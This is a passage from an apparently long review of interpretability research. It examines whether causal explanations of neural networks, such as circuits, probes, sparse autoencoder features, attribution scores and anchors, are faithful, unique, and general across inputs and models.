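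They found something similar in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to look for a direction that encodes which name came first, information the model uses to choose its answer. They searched an MLP layer (a block of neurons that processes each position separately) that Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little to this task. They also searched the residual stream, a running total that every layer reads from and adds to. They then removed the part of each direction that was disconnected from later computation, like h₁ in the example.

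| What they patched | Fall in the gap between the names | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Best direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Best direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

When Makelov and colleagues removed the disconnected part of each direction, the one in the MLP layer lost most of its effect, while the one in the residual stream kept nearly all of it. They call the first result an interpretability illusion and the second a success.

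Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label "illusion". They applied the same test to h₃, the agreed correct explanation in the small network. Patching h₃ without its disconnected part raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the correct explanation too. They also regard a direction that changes 4.2% of answers as the result of a failed search rather than an illusion. The gap can shrink by half without changing any answers, for example when the probability of the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%.

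They also object to an experiment on factual recall in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. A direction that turns "Rome" into "Paris" for one pair may fit only a trivial algorithm that returns the other prompt's answer. The two prompts in the refusal example avoid this problem because neither produces the predicted output on its own.

Makelov and colleagues had already conceded that the roles in the small network are somewhat artificial, since redescribing its hidden layer can make the "illusory" direction the faithful one. They also defend measuring the gap, because several components that each halve it could together change the answer.

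The small network doesn't settle the dispute, but the GPT-2 results favour Makelov and colleagues on what the model normally does. Patching the whole MLP layer didn't reduce the gap at all, so the layer apparently contributes nothing to this choice in ordinary use. Yet patching one direction inside it could halve the gap. The layer might contain two signals that usually cancel out, but Makelov and colleagues doubt that this happens in as many layers as their results would require. Such a direction could still help someone control a chatbot's refusals, but anyone using it to explain a refusal should first check whether patching the whole component has any effect.

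### Many explanations that fit equally well

Even if a network uses every component in a circuit, other circuits may pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks so small that they could list every possible circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Several algorithms can do this. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another checks separately for each of the two cases where only one input is 1.

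They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's output perfectly. These circuits had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each in terms of logic gates, for a total of 45,543 explanations. The researchers also started with only two candidate algorithms and looked for them in the network. They found 159 places where one of the two fitted with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, and each algorithm fitted in at least one place.

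As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the approach that starts with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that starts with algorithms. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, though the decline levelled off after four gates. No network had just one explanation under the circuits-first approach, and fewer than 2% had just one under the algorithms-first approach.

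These counts probably overstate the problem for circuits. Méloux and colleagues accepted any circuit that worked on its own, without applying the completeness and minimality tests that Wang and colleagues used. Those tests would presumably eliminate many of the 85. However, choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are very different from language models, but say that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at larger scales needs to show why. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

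One response is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. If two circuits both predict when a chatbot will refuse and both let engineers control it, the engineers may not care which is right. Méloux and colleagues note that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities but make identical predictions. The comparison works only if the rival circuits also agree on new cases. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that explanations which fit the same observations can diverge arbitrarily on unseen data. An engineer who edits one circuit may also find that another still produces the old behaviour.

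The paper distinguishes two reasons why an explanation may not be unique, each with a different remedy. The main problem for probes and sparse autoencoders is underspecification, where many models fit the same data. Researchers can reduce it by limiting the permitted explanations, for example to simple probes. The main problem for circuits is overdetermination, where the network itself contains several pathways that are each sufficient to produce the behaviour. Researchers then need more targeted interventions, such as ablating two suspected pathways separately and together.

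### Maps powerful enough to fit anything

Causal abstraction has a further problem when researchers have too much freedom in matching the algorithm to the network. They match the two using an alignment map, a function that converts activations into a form where separate parts correspond to the algorithm's variables. DAS uses a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible function. Sutter and colleagues proved that almost any algorithm fits almost any network if there is no limit on the map.

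The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations and that some setting of the activations can produce each output. A sufficiently complex map can then perform the computation that the explanation attributes to the network, by working out the input from the activations, running the algorithm itself, and choosing activations that make the network give the algorithm's answer.

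This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues fitted non-linear maps between language models with random weights and an algorithm for completing the sentence about Mary and John. Interchange intervention accuracy reached 100%, even though these models can't complete the sentence. They also got the algorithm to fit the smallest trained models they tested, which can't do the task either.

Most researchers already restrict maps to linear functions, which prevents this. But there is growing evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly, and a linear map would miss those. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, because they see no principled way to decide how complex a map should be allowed to be.

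They found that simpler maps were enough for a perfect fit as training progressed. As a partial answer, researchers could therefore use random networks as a control here too, comparing how complex a map the trained model and a random copy each need.

### Comparing methods on the same interventions

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues released in 2025, compares methods on four tasks and five language models. It has two parts, one for methods that find circuits and one for methods that locate an algorithm's variables. DAS did best at locating variables, while features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons. DAS had an advantage because it learns from examples of the target variable, whereas sparse autoencoders learn their features without information about the task. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a feature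 people can label is also a variable the model uses.

Attribution methods can rank sparse autoencoder features by importance, and interventions can test the ranking. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested such rankings in GPT-2 small with sentences from film reviews. They trained probes to predict from the activations of 32,768 features whether a sentence was positive, and used SHAP and other methods to score each feature's contribution to the prediction. Then they increased the features in GPT-2 one at a time and measured the change in the likelihood of "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word.

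The table shows how well the scores matched the measured effects for 116 features that were active reasonably often. Importance compares only the sizes of the scores and effects, while direction also compares their signs.

| Type of probe | Score | Correlation with importance | Correlation with direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Linear | Probe's own weights | 0.10 | 0.41 |
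| Small neural network | SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Small neural network | Integrated gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |

SHAP gave a modest indication of which features mattered, but none of whether they made the model more positive or more negative. The linear probe's weights gave a modest indication of the direction of the effects, but none of which features mattered. The correlations above 0.2 in the table are the only ones that are statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. For the neural-network probe, SHAP and the two gradient-based methods had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another, much higher than their correlations with the measured effects. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them is right.

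The result on direction doesn't show that SHAP fails in general, for two reasons. First, the scores explain the probe, while the interventions change GPT-2, so a score could be faithful to the probe and still fail this test. Second, the scores were averaged over many sentences. For a linear probe, SHAP values depend on how far each activation is from a baseline average. Over many sentences from the same dataset, these differences nearly cancel, so the sign of the average depends largely on which sentences were sampled. Scores for individual sentences avoid this problem and did better. Among features active in a sentence, their average correlation with direction was 0.14 for the linear probe, compared with −0.31 for the averaged scores.

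Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the sentiment came from. When they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, the attribution methods picked out the features whose activation had changed, scoring 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted a sentence's only emotional word, the score was 0.52. An auditor using these methods might therefore notice a feature whose presence pushed a model towards a decision, but miss one whose absence did.

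## Whether an explanation holds for inputs it was not drawn from

Auditors and engineers usually want to apply an explanation to cases beyond the ones that produced it. An explanation's generality is the range of inputs, interventions or models over which it stays true. Generality takes four forms, shown here for the explanation "high debt is the main reason this model refuses applicants", which a researcher drew from last year's applications.

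| What is new | What the explanation has to survive |
|---|---|
| Inputs of the same kind | Next week's applicants |
| Kinds of input | Students, or applications written in French |
| Interventions | Halving the debt, when the researcher only ever reset it to the average |
| Models | The version of the model that replaces this one |

An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail another. In the lending model with three warning flags, the explanation "removing one bureau's record changes nothing" holds for every applicant who has both records, but fails if someone removes both.

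An explanation generalises if it stays true of the model on new inputs, even if the model itself generalises badly and its outputs on those inputs are poor. For example, a model that refuses every French application has generalised badly, but the explanation "it refuses notes with few English words in them" may hold perfectly. An explanation also isn't general just because the method that produced it runs on many models. LIME works on any classifier because it needs only the outputs, but each explanation it produces is about one model and one input.

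### Precision and coverage

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) begin *Anchors* with a weakness of LIME, their earlier method. LIME might show "not" contributing to a positive prediction for "This movie is not bad." A reader could then expect "not" to have the same effect in "This movie is not very good", where it contributes to a negative one. The explanation may be accurate near the first sentence, but it doesn't show how far from that sentence it applies.

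Their alternative is an if-then rule called an anchor. For example, if a review contains "not" and "bad", the model will almost always call it positive. Two numbers describe a rule A for an input x:

precision(A) = E[1 if f(z) = f(x), else 0], over inputs z that satisfy A

coverage(A) = P(A applies to z), over all inputs z

Suppose a lender's model refuses 400 of 1,000 applicants, and one of those refused has high debts and started a new job this year. Two rules fit this applicant:

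| Rule for refusal | Applies to | Of these, refused | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High debt and under a year in the job | 50 | 49 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| High debt | 300 | 240 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

The narrow rule is nearly always right but accounts for only 49 of the 400 refusals. The broad one accounts for 240 but is wrong about 60 people. Ribeiro and colleagues set a minimum precision of 0.95 and choose the rule with the widest coverage among those that reach it, so they would report the narrow rule. Preferring wide coverage also discourages pointless conditions, because a rule such as "high debt, under a year in the job and born in March" might be just as precise but would apply to fewer people.

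Precision needs to be compared with the overall refusal rate. If the model refused 80% of all applicants, a precision of 0.80 would mean that high debt made no difference.

The trade-off also appears with real models. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) compared Anchors with a method that has no minimum precision. Every anchor had a precision above 0.95, while the other method's rules were mostly between 0.8 and 0.9. But on the most complex type of model, the other method's rules covered more cases on every dataset where that method could run. In *A Comparative Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2021), an anchor for a patient who a model predicted would die had a precision of 0.96 and a coverage of 0.22, so it did not apply to nearly four in five patients.

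Computing coverage also takes a lot of computation. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) notes that the standard software for text looks for the shortest rule instead, since short rules tend to cover more.

Both numbers depend on where the inputs z come from. For tables of data, Ribeiro and colleagues hold the features in the rule fixed and take the rest from another row, which can create applicants who couldn't exist. For images, they paste parts of one photograph over another, and they admit that the results are quite unrealistic. An anchor's precision of 0.98 is therefore measured on one population of inputs and may not hold on another.

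### When an effect carries over to a new population

Transportability is the part of causal inference that deals with this problem. Bareinboim and Pearl developed it to determine when an effect measured in one population can be used to work out the effect in another. In the simplest case, the two populations contain the same groups in different proportions, and the effect within each group is the same in both. The new effect is then a reweighted average:

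CaCE in the new population = Σ (CaCE in group g) × (share of group g in the new population)

Suppose an informal tone lowers the probability of approval by 0.05 for employees and by 0.25 for students. If 10% of the bank's applicants are students and the rest are employees, the average effect is −0.07. If the bank starts lending mainly to students and their share rises to 60%, the average effect becomes −0.17. The old average is wrong for the new population, but the two group effects are enough to calculate the new one.

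The calculation fails if the groups leave out something that changes the effect. For example, tone might matter more in long notes, and the new students might write longer notes than the old ones did. The calculation also fails if the new population includes a group that nobody measured, such as people applying in French, because reweighting the English results can't show the effect for that group.

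Joshi and colleagues want researchers to apply this theory to language models. They think the likely reason that edits to a model's stored facts often fail to carry over is that the people making the edits never checked which conditions had to stay the same. They leave open whether the theory can predict beforehand which prompts an edit will work on.

### Regular explanations and true ones

Two studies were meant to test explanations on new inputs of the same kind, which should be the easy case, but they measured something slightly different.

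Tan (2023), in *The Generalizability of Explanations*, reasons that a well-trained model follows rules, so good explanations of it should too. Tan trained a network to reproduce a given method's attribution maps from images of handwritten digits, then tested the network on new images. The method's score is the product of two parts. The first measures how closely the network's maps match the method's own. Tan points out that a method could do well on this part by giving every image the same map, so the second part measures whether maps for the same digit resemble each other more than maps for different digits do.

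| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.479 |
| LIME, 100 altered copies per image | 0.479 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.330 |
| Plain gradients | 0.241 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.200 |
| Random maps | 0.019 |

The score does detect noise. LIME scored 0.031 when it used only 10 altered copies of each image and 0.536 when it used 500. But the score doesn't measure whether the maps are true of the classifier, because scoring them doesn't involve changing an image and checking how the classifier responds. A method that traced the outline of each digit would produce maps that are easy to learn, similar for every 3, and different for a 3 and a 7. Guided backpropagation behaves much like this. It failed the randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues but scores higher here than plain gradients, which passed. Averaging the gradients over noisy copies of the image raised their score from 0.241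 to 0.514, which may only mean that smooth maps are easier to predict. A low score is also ambiguous, because accurate explanations of an erratic model would be erratic too.

In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) define explanations by what happens when they erase concepts from a vision model's activations. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that preserves the prediction when every other concept is erased. For a picture of a ship, "harbour" alone might be enough. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose erasure changes the prediction.

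Canizales and colleagues then gather explanations for a whole behaviour, such as every truck that the model fails to recognise. To test generality, they split these images at random into two groups, list the K most frequent explanations in each, and divide the number of explanations on both lists by the number on at least one. If two lists of five have four explanations in common, the overlap is 4/6, or 0.67. They tried values of K from 1 to 5 and found that the most frequent explanations were stable in most cases. Long explanations were less stable, partly because two explanations that differ by a single concept count as completely different. Ten explanations or fewer were usually enough to cover every image of a behaviour.

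With thousands of possible explanations, lists like these would almost never match by luck, but they could match because of a flaw in the method, which would affect both halves. Canizales and colleagues acknowledge that erasing one concept can alter others. Among the five explanations that covered the most satellite images of annual crops were "fairy" and "coal". These might stand in for some colour or texture that disappears along with them, in which case the overlap would be high and the label still wrong. In the method's favour, each explanation covered a much smaller share of the images when the researchers mixed several behaviours together, so these aren't stock explanations that fit any picture. However, a random split can only test the first form of generality, because both halves contain the same kind of photograph.

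### Neurons that change their meaning

Researchers often label a neuron by finding the inputs that activate it most and looking for what they have in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tried this on several datasets. The questions from the website Quora that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer asked about the meaning of songs. The Wikipedia sentences that most activated it were about historical events and began with a date. The sentences from novels that most activated it described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher who used only one of these datasets would have arrived at a clear and confident label, but that label would have depended on which dataset they used.

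They repeated this with 25 neurons and four datasets. Two annotators looked for patterns without knowing whether they were seeing a neuron's top ten sentences or ten random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons and 14% of the random sets. The patterns for a given neuron changed with the dataset, with an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Random directions, meaning arbitrary mixtures of neurons, also produced a pattern 82% of the time, so finding one doesn't show that a neuron is special.

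Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. Each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, so the sentences furthest along a given direction come from a different region for each dataset. Similar sentences lie close together within a region, so those furthest along the direction tend to resemble each other. Some annotators also see patterns more readily than others.

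Some meanings did carry over between datasets. They sorted sentences into five bands by how strongly they activated a neuron, and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from band to band. In each dataset, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, against 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% showed one in all four datasets, but that is still far more than chance would produce in all four. Most of the words were very common ones such as "can" and "is", which would make poor labels for a neuron.

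*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons that promote one particular next word are safer to label, because they should do the same thing in any text. It also takes its prompts from at least two different collections. It concedes that the illusion could return if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one kind of text. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing any label on several datasets, which takes little work and would have exposed the illusion in neuron 221 at once.

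### Simplified models that part from the original

A second illusion arises when researchers simplify a network to understand it, for example by keeping only the few directions in which its activations vary most. They may assume that what they learn about the simplified model is true of the original. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* by running both models on new kinds of input.

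They trained small language models on strings of nested brackets, such as "([]){}", with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. The models had to predict closing brackets, which requires finding the most recent unmatched opening bracket. They were almost perfect on arrangements of brackets they had never seen, and about 75% accurate on strings nested more deeply than any in training.

Friedman and colleagues then simplified the part of each model that decides which earlier bracket to attend to. With as few as four dimensions left, the simplified model matched the original's answer almost 100% of the time on familiar arrangements. On unfamiliar ones, their answers often differed, although the original was still nearly always right. The simplified model seems to have kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth. This is often enough for easy strings, but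 the original used finer distinctions on hard ones.

Another simplification failed in the opposite direction. It made the model attend only to its top-ranked bracket instead of spreading its attention over several. The simplified model matched the original except on the deepest strings, where it was slightly more accurate, so someone who studied only it would have overestimated the original on those strings. For safety purposes, overestimating a model is worse than underestimating it, because it hides failures.

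They found a similar gap in larger models trained on Java to predict the next character of code. The simplified versions matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was especially wide for words that had appeared earlier in the code. Simplifying one attention head, which seemed to copy such words, left 75% of predictions unchanged in Java but as few as 61% in an unfamiliar language. There was no gap on Java code with deeper nesting, perhaps because real code contains other clues to which bracket comes next.

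Friedman and colleagues expect that choosing the simplification using a wider range of inputs would help in some cases, but a feature can matter a great deal while accounting for little of the variation in the activations. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), for example, researchers who kept only the two main directions of a network's activations could still recover an easy feature perfectly, but a harder one only at chance. They needed at least four directions to recover the harder one. All these networks are small. Friedman and colleagues also simplified only one component at a time, and they suspect that simplifying a whole circuit would make the gap larger.

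### Probes, circuits and steering vectors on new prompts

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of test on Gemma 2 9B, comparing ordinary probes trained on the raw activations with probes trained on features from a sparse autoencoder. They trained both kinds on ordinary data and tested them on eight altered datasets. Some were in another language, some used cartoon characters in place of historical figures, and some were extreme versions of a grammar or logic task. The sparse autoencoder probes often did worse than the ordinary ones, although labelled features might be expected to transfer better because a concept should stay the same when the wording changes.

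One of the tasks was to detect whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". A feature that a language model had labelled "mentions of living rooms" scored 0.99 on English sentences and 0.64 on French translations, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers had the phrase translated into 15 languages and found the feature most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. The label was accurate for the sentences it was based on, but the feature responded to certain English words rather than to the idea of a living room.

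They also tested whether irrelevant features, such as one for scientific equipment, were causing the probes to fail. Removing these features raised the score on shifted data by 0.024 for living rooms and 0.052 for one of the other tasks. These gains were much smaller than the drops caused by the shift, so the relevant features were also failing to transfer.

An explanation can also depend on an accident of the dataset. One feature distinguished ChatGPT's writing from human writing with a score of 0.82, but it was active mainly on punctuation. In that dataset, the AI texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. The feature would presumably be useless on a dataset from which this difference had been removed.

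There is less direct evidence about circuits. Wang and colleagues caused GPT-2 small to make a mistake by repeating a name in the prompt. This supports their circuit, but it doesn't show that the same heads were responsible on the altered prompts, which would require repeating the ablations on those prompts. Joshi and colleagues report that circuits can be brittle under this kind of shift. Miller and colleagues in effect tested the third form of generality by varying the type of ablation, and the circuit's score changed.

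To test a steering vector, a researcher can derive it from one set of prompts, add it at several strengths while the model answers a different set, and see whether refusals rise at the same rate as on the first set. According to Joshi and colleagues, earlier studies found that steering vectors become miscalibrated on unfamiliar inputs, and that edits to a model's facts can fail when someone rephrases the question. Edits that work separately may also fail when combined, so testing each one alone doesn't show whether they will work together.

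### Proxy tasks or identifiability

Researchers disagree about what to learn from these failures. Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 for a pragmatic approach, in which researchers choose proxy tasks where success would mean progress towards an ultimate goal, then judge methods by their performance on those tasks. A sparse autoencoder, for example, would no longer count as successful just because it reconstructs activations accurately.

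Because nobody knows which concepts a language model really uses, Kantamneni and colleagues propose testing sparse autoencoders against strong baselines on a practical task that is hard to fake. Across 113 datasets, adding sparse autoencoder probes to a set of standard methods brought no overall improvement, even when data was scarce or mislabelled, which the features' labels alone would not have revealed. The choice of baseline mattered a great deal. The sparse autoencoder probes won on 19.6% of the datasets tested when they could use every word of the text and the baselines could use only the last one, but on only 8.7% when the baselines could use every word too.

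Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy is informative only if it rules out other explanations that would do equally well on the proxy and then fail at the real goal, which is a requirement of identifiability. They regard the poor results under shift as a failure to identify the right feature rather than a flaw in sparse autoencoders as such. The living room case fits this view well, because the phrase and the idea always occur together in English sentences, so no amount of English data can show which of them a feature tracks. A researcher who asked what the data could distinguish would have known to include translations. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about sentiment and topic, which no method can separate if the two always change together in the examples.

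Their demand is also more modest than it sounds, because how much must be identified depends on the task. A classifier only needs a representation in which the two classes stay separable. Steering requires identifying the right group of dimensions, and only editing a particular piece of knowledge requires identifying individual elements.

The evidence so far favours testing. A proxy task with shifted data revealed the problem with the living room feature, and Joshi and colleagues explained it afterwards in terms of identifiability. They say their framework makes such failures predictable, but concede that nobody has yet validated it by making predictions in advance. The framework's guarantees also rest on assumptions about how concepts vary in the data, which are hard to check for a large language model.

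But a set of proxy tasks covers only the shifts that someone thought to include. A bank expanding into France can translate a few hundred applications and check whether its explanations hold. A company cannot do the same to find out whether its chatbot will resist tricks that nobody has invented. It has to assume that new tricks will resemble the old ones in whatever respects matter to the explanation, and Joshi and colleagues are right that it should at least state those respects.

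## Whether an explanation of one model holds for another

The bank in the loan example will eventually replace its model. The new one might make nearly the same decisions for different reasons, and the old explanations would then be wrong for it. Researchers have a similar problem, because working out a circuit takes so much effort that they usually do it in one small model, but they often draw conclusions about language models in general. The circuit for choosing between "Mary" and "John" comes from GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Most searches for circuits still use models with about 8 billion parameters or fewer, according to *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2026).

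Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, treats whether an explanation carries over to other models as a sampling problem. A psychologist who tests fifty people hopes they represent a larger population, but someone who studies GPT-2 small has a sample of one, and it isn't clear what population it represents. Models differ in architecture, training data and random seed, and any of these differences might change the mechanism being explained.

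Trott argues that researchers would need a way to describe how circuits in different models resemble each other, even if automated tools soon found the circuits in every new model and removed the need to extrapolate. That seems right for science, though a company that could easily check each model would have less use for a general theory.

### Five kinds of correspondence

Two models can't literally have the same attention head. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect the third head in one model to match the third head in another. Trott proposes five other ways mechanisms could correspond between models.

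| Correspondence | What the models have in common | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Some component does the same job | Both have a head that copies the right name to the output |
| Developmental | The component appears at the same stage of training | The head forms after about 2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) |
| Positional | It is in the same place, in absolute or relative terms | The head is halfway through the layers |
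| Relational | It interacts with other components in the same way | The head depends on another head that marks repeated names |
| Configurational | It has the same geometry | The head's weights lie in the same region of the space of possible weights |

Trott considers only the functional kind strictly necessary for saying that two circuits do the same thing. The others make the claim stronger and more specific. For example, *What, Where, and How* (2026) finds that code models differ in where they represent program structure, with DeepSeek doing so in early layers and Qwen in late ones. The claim that code models represent program structure could therefore hold for both, even though the more specific claim that they do so in early layers holds only for DeepSeek.

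### Consistent timing, inconsistent position

Trott tested the developmental and positional kinds on previous-token heads, which attend from each token to the one before it. These heads are simple and useful for predicting text, so they should be common to many models if any mechanism is. The test used Pythia, a family of models released for research, in four sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Each size had nine versions with different random seeds, which determine the random numbers used in training.

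Trott ran all 36 models on ten English stories, using copies saved at 16 points during training, and scored every head by its average attention to the previous token:

R = (1/(n − 1)) Σᵢ A(i, i − 1)

Here n is the number of tokens in a sentence, A(i, i − 1) is the share of token i's attention that goes to the token before it, and the sum starts at the second token.

The highest score in each model rose sharply at around step 1,000, after about 2 billion of the 300 billion tokens used in training. The curves for two models had an average correlation of 0.99 if the models were the same size and 0.95 if they weren't. The position of the strongest heads was much less consistent. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others, and models of different sizes had little in common beyond some tendency to peak in the middle layers.

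Any two curves that start low, jump once at about the same time and then level off will correlate strongly, so the high correlations show little beyond the shared timing of the jump. That timing may depend on the models' shared training data. Trott also identified the heads only by where they attend, without ablating them, so the experiment doesn't establish the functional correspondence that the other kinds are supposed to strengthen.

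### Circuits across training runs and sizes

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) intervened on attention heads and followed the circuits for four simple tasks through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The functions of individual heads changed during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one name mover head formed after about 4 billion tokens and stopped copying names at about 30 billion. Other heads took over its function, and the model's performance stayed stable.

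The algorithm persisted even as the heads that carried it out changed. For the task with "Mary" and "John", Tigges and colleagues used path patching to measure how much of each step depended on the expected type of head. The share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step, both through the rest of training and in models up to 2.8 billion parameters. The circuits differed slightly between model sizes. For example, the 160-million-parameter model's circuit lacked one type of head. They warn that harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms, and that all the Pythia models have similar designs and the same training setup.

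In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 50 copies of each smaller design and 5 of each design the size of GPT-2 small, each copy from a different random seed. For every head, they found the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of each other copy, then averaged these similarities. In one eight-layer design, the average was 1.0 (a perfect match) in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. In the deeper designs, the middle layers were the least stable, and longer prompts made them even less stable. Weight decay, a training technique that keeps the weights small, made heads in the deeper models more stable with almost no loss in performance.

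They conclude that a circuit may be an accident of a single training run if researchers haven't checked it in others. The check is worth doing, but a low similarity score doesn't prove that the mechanism is different, since the heads in Pythia changed roles while the algorithm stayed the same. Even within one model, circuits with different connections can work in similar ways. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared circuits found with different groups of inputs. In a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, two such circuits shared, on average, only 37% of all the connections found in either. Yet connections found with only one group of inputs tended to help nearly as much on the others.

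*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against shared mechanisms. Xu ablated groups of heads in three models of similar size from different training pipelines, again using sentences like the one about Mary and John. The table shows the resulting change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
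| Previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Name movers | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Heads that suppress the repeated name | −33 | −32 | +1 |

Each model seems to depend most on a different type of head. Xu also tried three other tasks. Among the twelve combinations of task and model, no two had both the same most important type of head and a similar effect.

There are two reasons to be cautious. First, Xu reports that GPT-2 small prefers the right name only 57% of the time, while Wang and colleagues found 99.3% with very similar sentences, so something in the two setups must differ. Second, ablating one group at a time can miss redundancy, as it did with the two credit bureaus' records. In Pythia 1B, ablating the name movers alone slightly improved accuracy, but ablating them together with the suppressing heads lowered it by 53 points, 20 more than ablating the suppressing heads alone, and made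 the model prefer the wrong name. The name movers therefore seem to do something useful that ablating them alone doesn't reveal. The three models may well have similar parts and rely on them to different degrees.

### From small models to larger ones

There is less evidence about large models. Shao and colleagues cite a 2023 study that recovered mechanisms in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies heads with significant causal effects in Llama models of up to 70 billion parameters and Qwen models of up to 32 billion. So interventions still work at these sizes, but a circuit found in a small model may not exist in a larger one.

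Shao and colleagues tested this more directly by predicting a larger model's circuit from a smaller one's:

ŝ = sW

The list s gives the importance of each component in the small model, W is a matrix learned from examples, and ŝ is the predicted importance of each component in the large model. To learn W, they replaced the activations of supposedly unimportant components with activations from an altered prompt, and adjusted W until the large model's output stayed close to normal. They then scored each predicted circuit by how much of the model's performance it recovered, averaged over circuits of different sizes. These are the best results for multiple-choice questions:

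| Models | Untrained W | Predicted circuit | Circuit found directly | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 105% |
| Llama-3, 1B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 34% |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 6% |
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 6% |

Shao and colleagues divide the predicted score by the direct one, which gives 28% and 29% for the two Qwen pairs. But an untrained matrix gets about a quarter of the direct score, so the last column shows only the improvement over that, and for Qwen almost nothing carried over. The method succeeded with the 3-billion-parameter Llama model partly because the direct method, which it was compared against, did much worse on that model than on the 8-billion-parameter one. The test set had only 50 questions. Researchers can use a small model's circuit to decide where to look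 in a slightly larger related model, but they still have to intervene on the larger model to check.

### Giving one model's reasoning to another

Explanations in words are easier to move between models. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) replaced one model's chain of thought with another's and measured how often models given the same text reached the same answer. To prevent copying, they first used a separate language model to delete any sentence that stated the answer.

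The study used five open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and two sets of 100 problems. One set asks for a clinical value based on a patient's notes, and the other asks for the rule that connects five pairs of inputs and outputs. Giving the models the same reasoning raised agreement between them from 25% to as much as 66% on the medical problems, and from 54% to 62% on the rule problems.

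Pal and colleagues also tried building the chain of thought one sentence at a time from several models, to make it less dependent on any one model's quirks. At each step, two models each generate three short candidates for the next sentence, and a third model scores them and selects the most predictable. With the right choice of models, this ensembling produced more agreement than using a single model's reasoning. Accuracy on the medical problems was similar, at 38% to 40% with ensembled reasoning and 37% to 39% with reasoning from any one of the three largest models.

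### What agreement shows

Pal and colleagues want to know whether a chain of thought captures something general about the problem. Agreement between models is weak evidence of this, because models could also agree by following whatever text they are given. Average accuracy on the medical problems was never above 41%, so when models agreed 66% of the time, at least 25 percentage points of that must have been agreement on wrong answers. GPT-OSS-20B also did worse when given bad reasoning. It got 45% of the medical problems right with no reasoning, but only 24% with reasoning from the smallest model.

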